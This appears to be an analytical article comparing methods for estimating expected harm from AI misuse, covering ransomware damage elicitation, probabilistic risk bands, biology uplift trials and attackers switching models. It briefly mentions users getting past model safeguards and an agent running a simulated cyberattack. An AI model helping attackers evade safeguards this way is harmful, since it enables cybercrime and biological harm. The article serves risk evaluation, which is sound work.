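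For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, the baseline without significant help from AI is 10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The damage figure includes $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, averaged over all victims because only about 30% pay. As a check, the team calculated that the ransoms would bring each gang member about $210,000 a year before costs, which it considers plausible.

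The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of its necessary steps, such as getting into the network, gaining wider access and encrypting the files. Experts estimate the chance of each step given success at the one before. Errors in these estimates build up quickly when multiplied. If the estimates for eight steps are each 20% too high, the result is 4.3 times the correct value.

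The team takes the hardest task an AI can solve on one of two benchmarks, Cybench's hacking puzzles or BountyBench's real software flaws, and asks experts to estimate what each factor would be if criminals had that AI. For the ransomware scenario, each expert gave 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for every one. The experts then discussed their estimates and did a second round. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Human experts covered only this scenario. For all nine scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values.

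The table gives the simulated experts' figures for the ransomware scenario. The first four rows assume the best AI of October 2025.

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Damage per year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Damage per year if AI could solve every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

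The damage estimate for 2025 AI spans a factor of 200. Expected harm is an average, so the top of the range strongly influences it. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $450 million, more than four times the most likely value.

An AI that solves every task only doubles the most likely figure, which is a small change compared with either range. But much of the uncertainty is common to both rows. For example, the number of gangs is unknown, but it is the same whichever AI they use. A comparison of two models should therefore first calculate the ratio of the two estimates from each expert's answers, then look at how the ratios vary. Murray and colleagues already draw all the values in each simulation run from a single expert, so their method could be extended to do this.

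The simulated experts are a weaker part of the work. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected AI to increase total risk much more, in places by more than ten times as much. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts estimated that 2025 AI reduced the risk. They reasoned partly that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the top of the distribution and lowered the average. An evaluator who compared two AI models this way could rank the better hacking assistant as safer because of how the simulated experts set their ranges.

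These models leave out safeguards and any response by defenders, and they assume that criminals have full access to the AI. The paper suggests multiplying by the chance of getting such access, and a time-based estimate like Clymer and colleagues' could provide that probability. For now, the method can compare AI systems only by what criminals could do with unprotected versions. It can't distinguish between systems that solve every task on both benchmarks, because their estimates are identical. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities.

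### Severity and likelihood in bands

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a sequence of events and estimates the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a version for AI and a spreadsheet for applying it. This version covers a much wider set of harms than the other two methods, including accidents and loss of control, but in less detail.

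Assessors work through a system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that end in harm and estimate the probability of each step. For a simple scenario, they might multiply the chances that the ability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. Results from other tests can inform these estimates. For example, if a red team got past a filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to evade the safeguards.

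The assessors then assign each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. Most likelihood levels span a factor of ten. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths.

When there is little data, bands reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure, but they are too wide to separate most models. The fifth severity level, for example, runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths. Combined with a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, it gives anywhere from 35 to 50,000 expected deaths, so two models in the same severity and likelihood bands could differ in expected harm by a factor of 1,400.

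Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single number for a whole system loses critical information about how its risks differ. Their report card therefore gives results by category, including six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. It also shows the highest risk level found anywhere, which is probably the figure most people would quote. Because that figure is a maximum and not a sum, a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same figure as a system with twenty, although a separate table of counts would show the difference.

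When assessors on a team disagree, they compare their reasons, and the report then uses the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimating one system's risk but can distort comparisons between systems. Suppose each assessor has an independent 20% chance of ending up one band too high. The highest estimate is then too high 36% of the time with two assessors and 74% of the time with six. Comparisons are most reliable between systems that the same team assessed with the same procedure.

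The severity table also shows that calculating expected harm still requires an exchange rate between deaths and money. At four of the six levels, the minimum figures equate one death with $10 million. At the other two, including the highest, they equate it with $1 million or less. A model that mainly risks deaths and one that mainly risks financial losses could swap ranks depending on which rate applies.

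### What people achieve with a model's help

All three methods need a link between a test score and what a person can do with the model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing cyber benchmark connects its scores to concrete threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself. Human uplift studies test the link directly by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do on the same tasks.

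Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with access to models beat the experts on three of them. The study was small, with 57 participants.

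The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with the model, even on the same kind of question.

Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that modelled the stages of producing a virus. They randomly assigned half to use language models with the safety classifiers switched off, while the rest had only the internet. With models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

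The group with models got further and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that a model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The expected-harm chain uses the difference in percentage points, which in this trial was −1.4, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. This result is compatible with both the 5 points assumed for model A and the 0.2 points assumed for model B. It rules out the 15-point rise, from 12% to 27%, that forecasters had expected.

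A larger trial would be of limited help. Researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point uplift on a 6.6% baseline, and the resulting interval would still be about seven points wide. They would need nearly 250,000 people in each group to detect B's 0.2-point uplift. Measuring intermediate steps provides more information per participant, but someone then has to estimate how much each extra step improves the chance of finishing.

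Using the ratio of 1.42 instead has the same problem, because the increase in risk depends on the baseline. Multiplying by 1.42 adds 2.8 percentage points to a 6.6% chance of success but only 0.04 points to a 0.1% chance. Real attackers' baseline is probably much lower than the trial's, because they would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants.

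Both studies used models from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn that their result isn't an estimate of the worst case. People may also have become better at using the models. Tests of cyberattacks measure potential harm more directly, because an agent can carry out the attack itself, as Kimi K3 did on a simulated network. The estimate therefore depends less on the novice's skill and more on how closely the simulation resembles a defended network.

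### Invented numbers

An obvious objection is that the figures look precise but are largely guesses. Reporting ranges or bands partly addresses this. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, which they can't do with a verdict of "moderate".

Any other ranking also depends on these assumptions but leaves them unstated. Someone who ranks model A as riskier because it is more capable is assuming that its uplift is more than 30 times B's, while someone who ranks B as riskier because it refuses less is assuming that A's uplift is less than 30 times B's. A composite index also implies one of these assumptions, and its designers usually haven't worked out which.

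This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them accurate. A figure such as $103 million a year is also easy to quote without its range. As with EuroSafeAI's slider, the break-even point is more useful than two totals. A is riskier if its uplift is more than 30 times B's, and estimates of that ratio run from 2.5 to 100.

Rare events are harder to handle because experience can't correct the estimates. Feedback is poor even in the example, where attacks aren't especially rare. With 1.0 expected extra attacks a year, there is a 37% chance of seeing none, and with 1.2 the chance is 30%. A year with no extra attacks is therefore almost no evidence about which model is riskier, and waiting for evidence is impractical for a harm expected once in a thousand years.

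The usual reply is to estimate the individual steps instead, since there is data for some of them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. But a reactor consists of parts with known or modelled failure rates, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that current AI systems can't be divided up that way. They argue that for global catastrophes, the size of the harm and a reasoned case that it could happen matter more than a precise probability. That argument supports taking precautions with both models in a comparison, but it doesn't help rank them when each estimate spans several orders of magnitude.

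A guaranteed loss of $100 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but many governments would worry more about the second. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability that harm exceeds some amount. Ranking models by that probability can produce a different order from ranking them by expected harm.

Expert disagreement about factors the models share affects estimates of total harm more than it affects the ranking. If one expert expects 100 attackers and another expects 10,000, their harm estimates differ a hundredfold, but they rank A and B the same way. If one thinks A's uplift is 20 times B's and the other thinks it is 40 times, they can rank the models in opposite orders, although their estimates differ only by a factor of two. An evaluator with limited time from experts should use it to estimate that ratio.

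### Attackers who switch models

The chain treats each model as if it were the only one available. Suppose instead that all 1,000 attackers try A first, and the 980 it stops then try B. The 20 who get past A's safeguards produce 1.0 extra attack, and the 588 who get past B's produce 1.18. Removing A would prevent 0.98 attacks and removing B would prevent 1.18, so the ranking stays the same.

If an open-weight model is then released that gives anyone the same 0.2 points of uplift as B, B adds nothing, because every attacker already has that much help. A still adds 4.8 points for 20 people, or 0.96 expected attacks. A is now the riskier model, although neither A nor B has changed.

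Clymer and colleagues' formula can handle this if the case without the assistant includes the other models people can use. The result then changes with every new release, as marginal risk always does. As with jailbreak ratings, a second figure measured against a fixed baseline would therefore help.

Attackers can also combine models, taking a plan from one and working code from another. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could consult several models on the same problem, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. Suppose A alone adds 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, B alone adds 0.2, and the two together add 8. The remaining 2.8 points come from having both models, so no calculation for a single model can attribute them to A or B.
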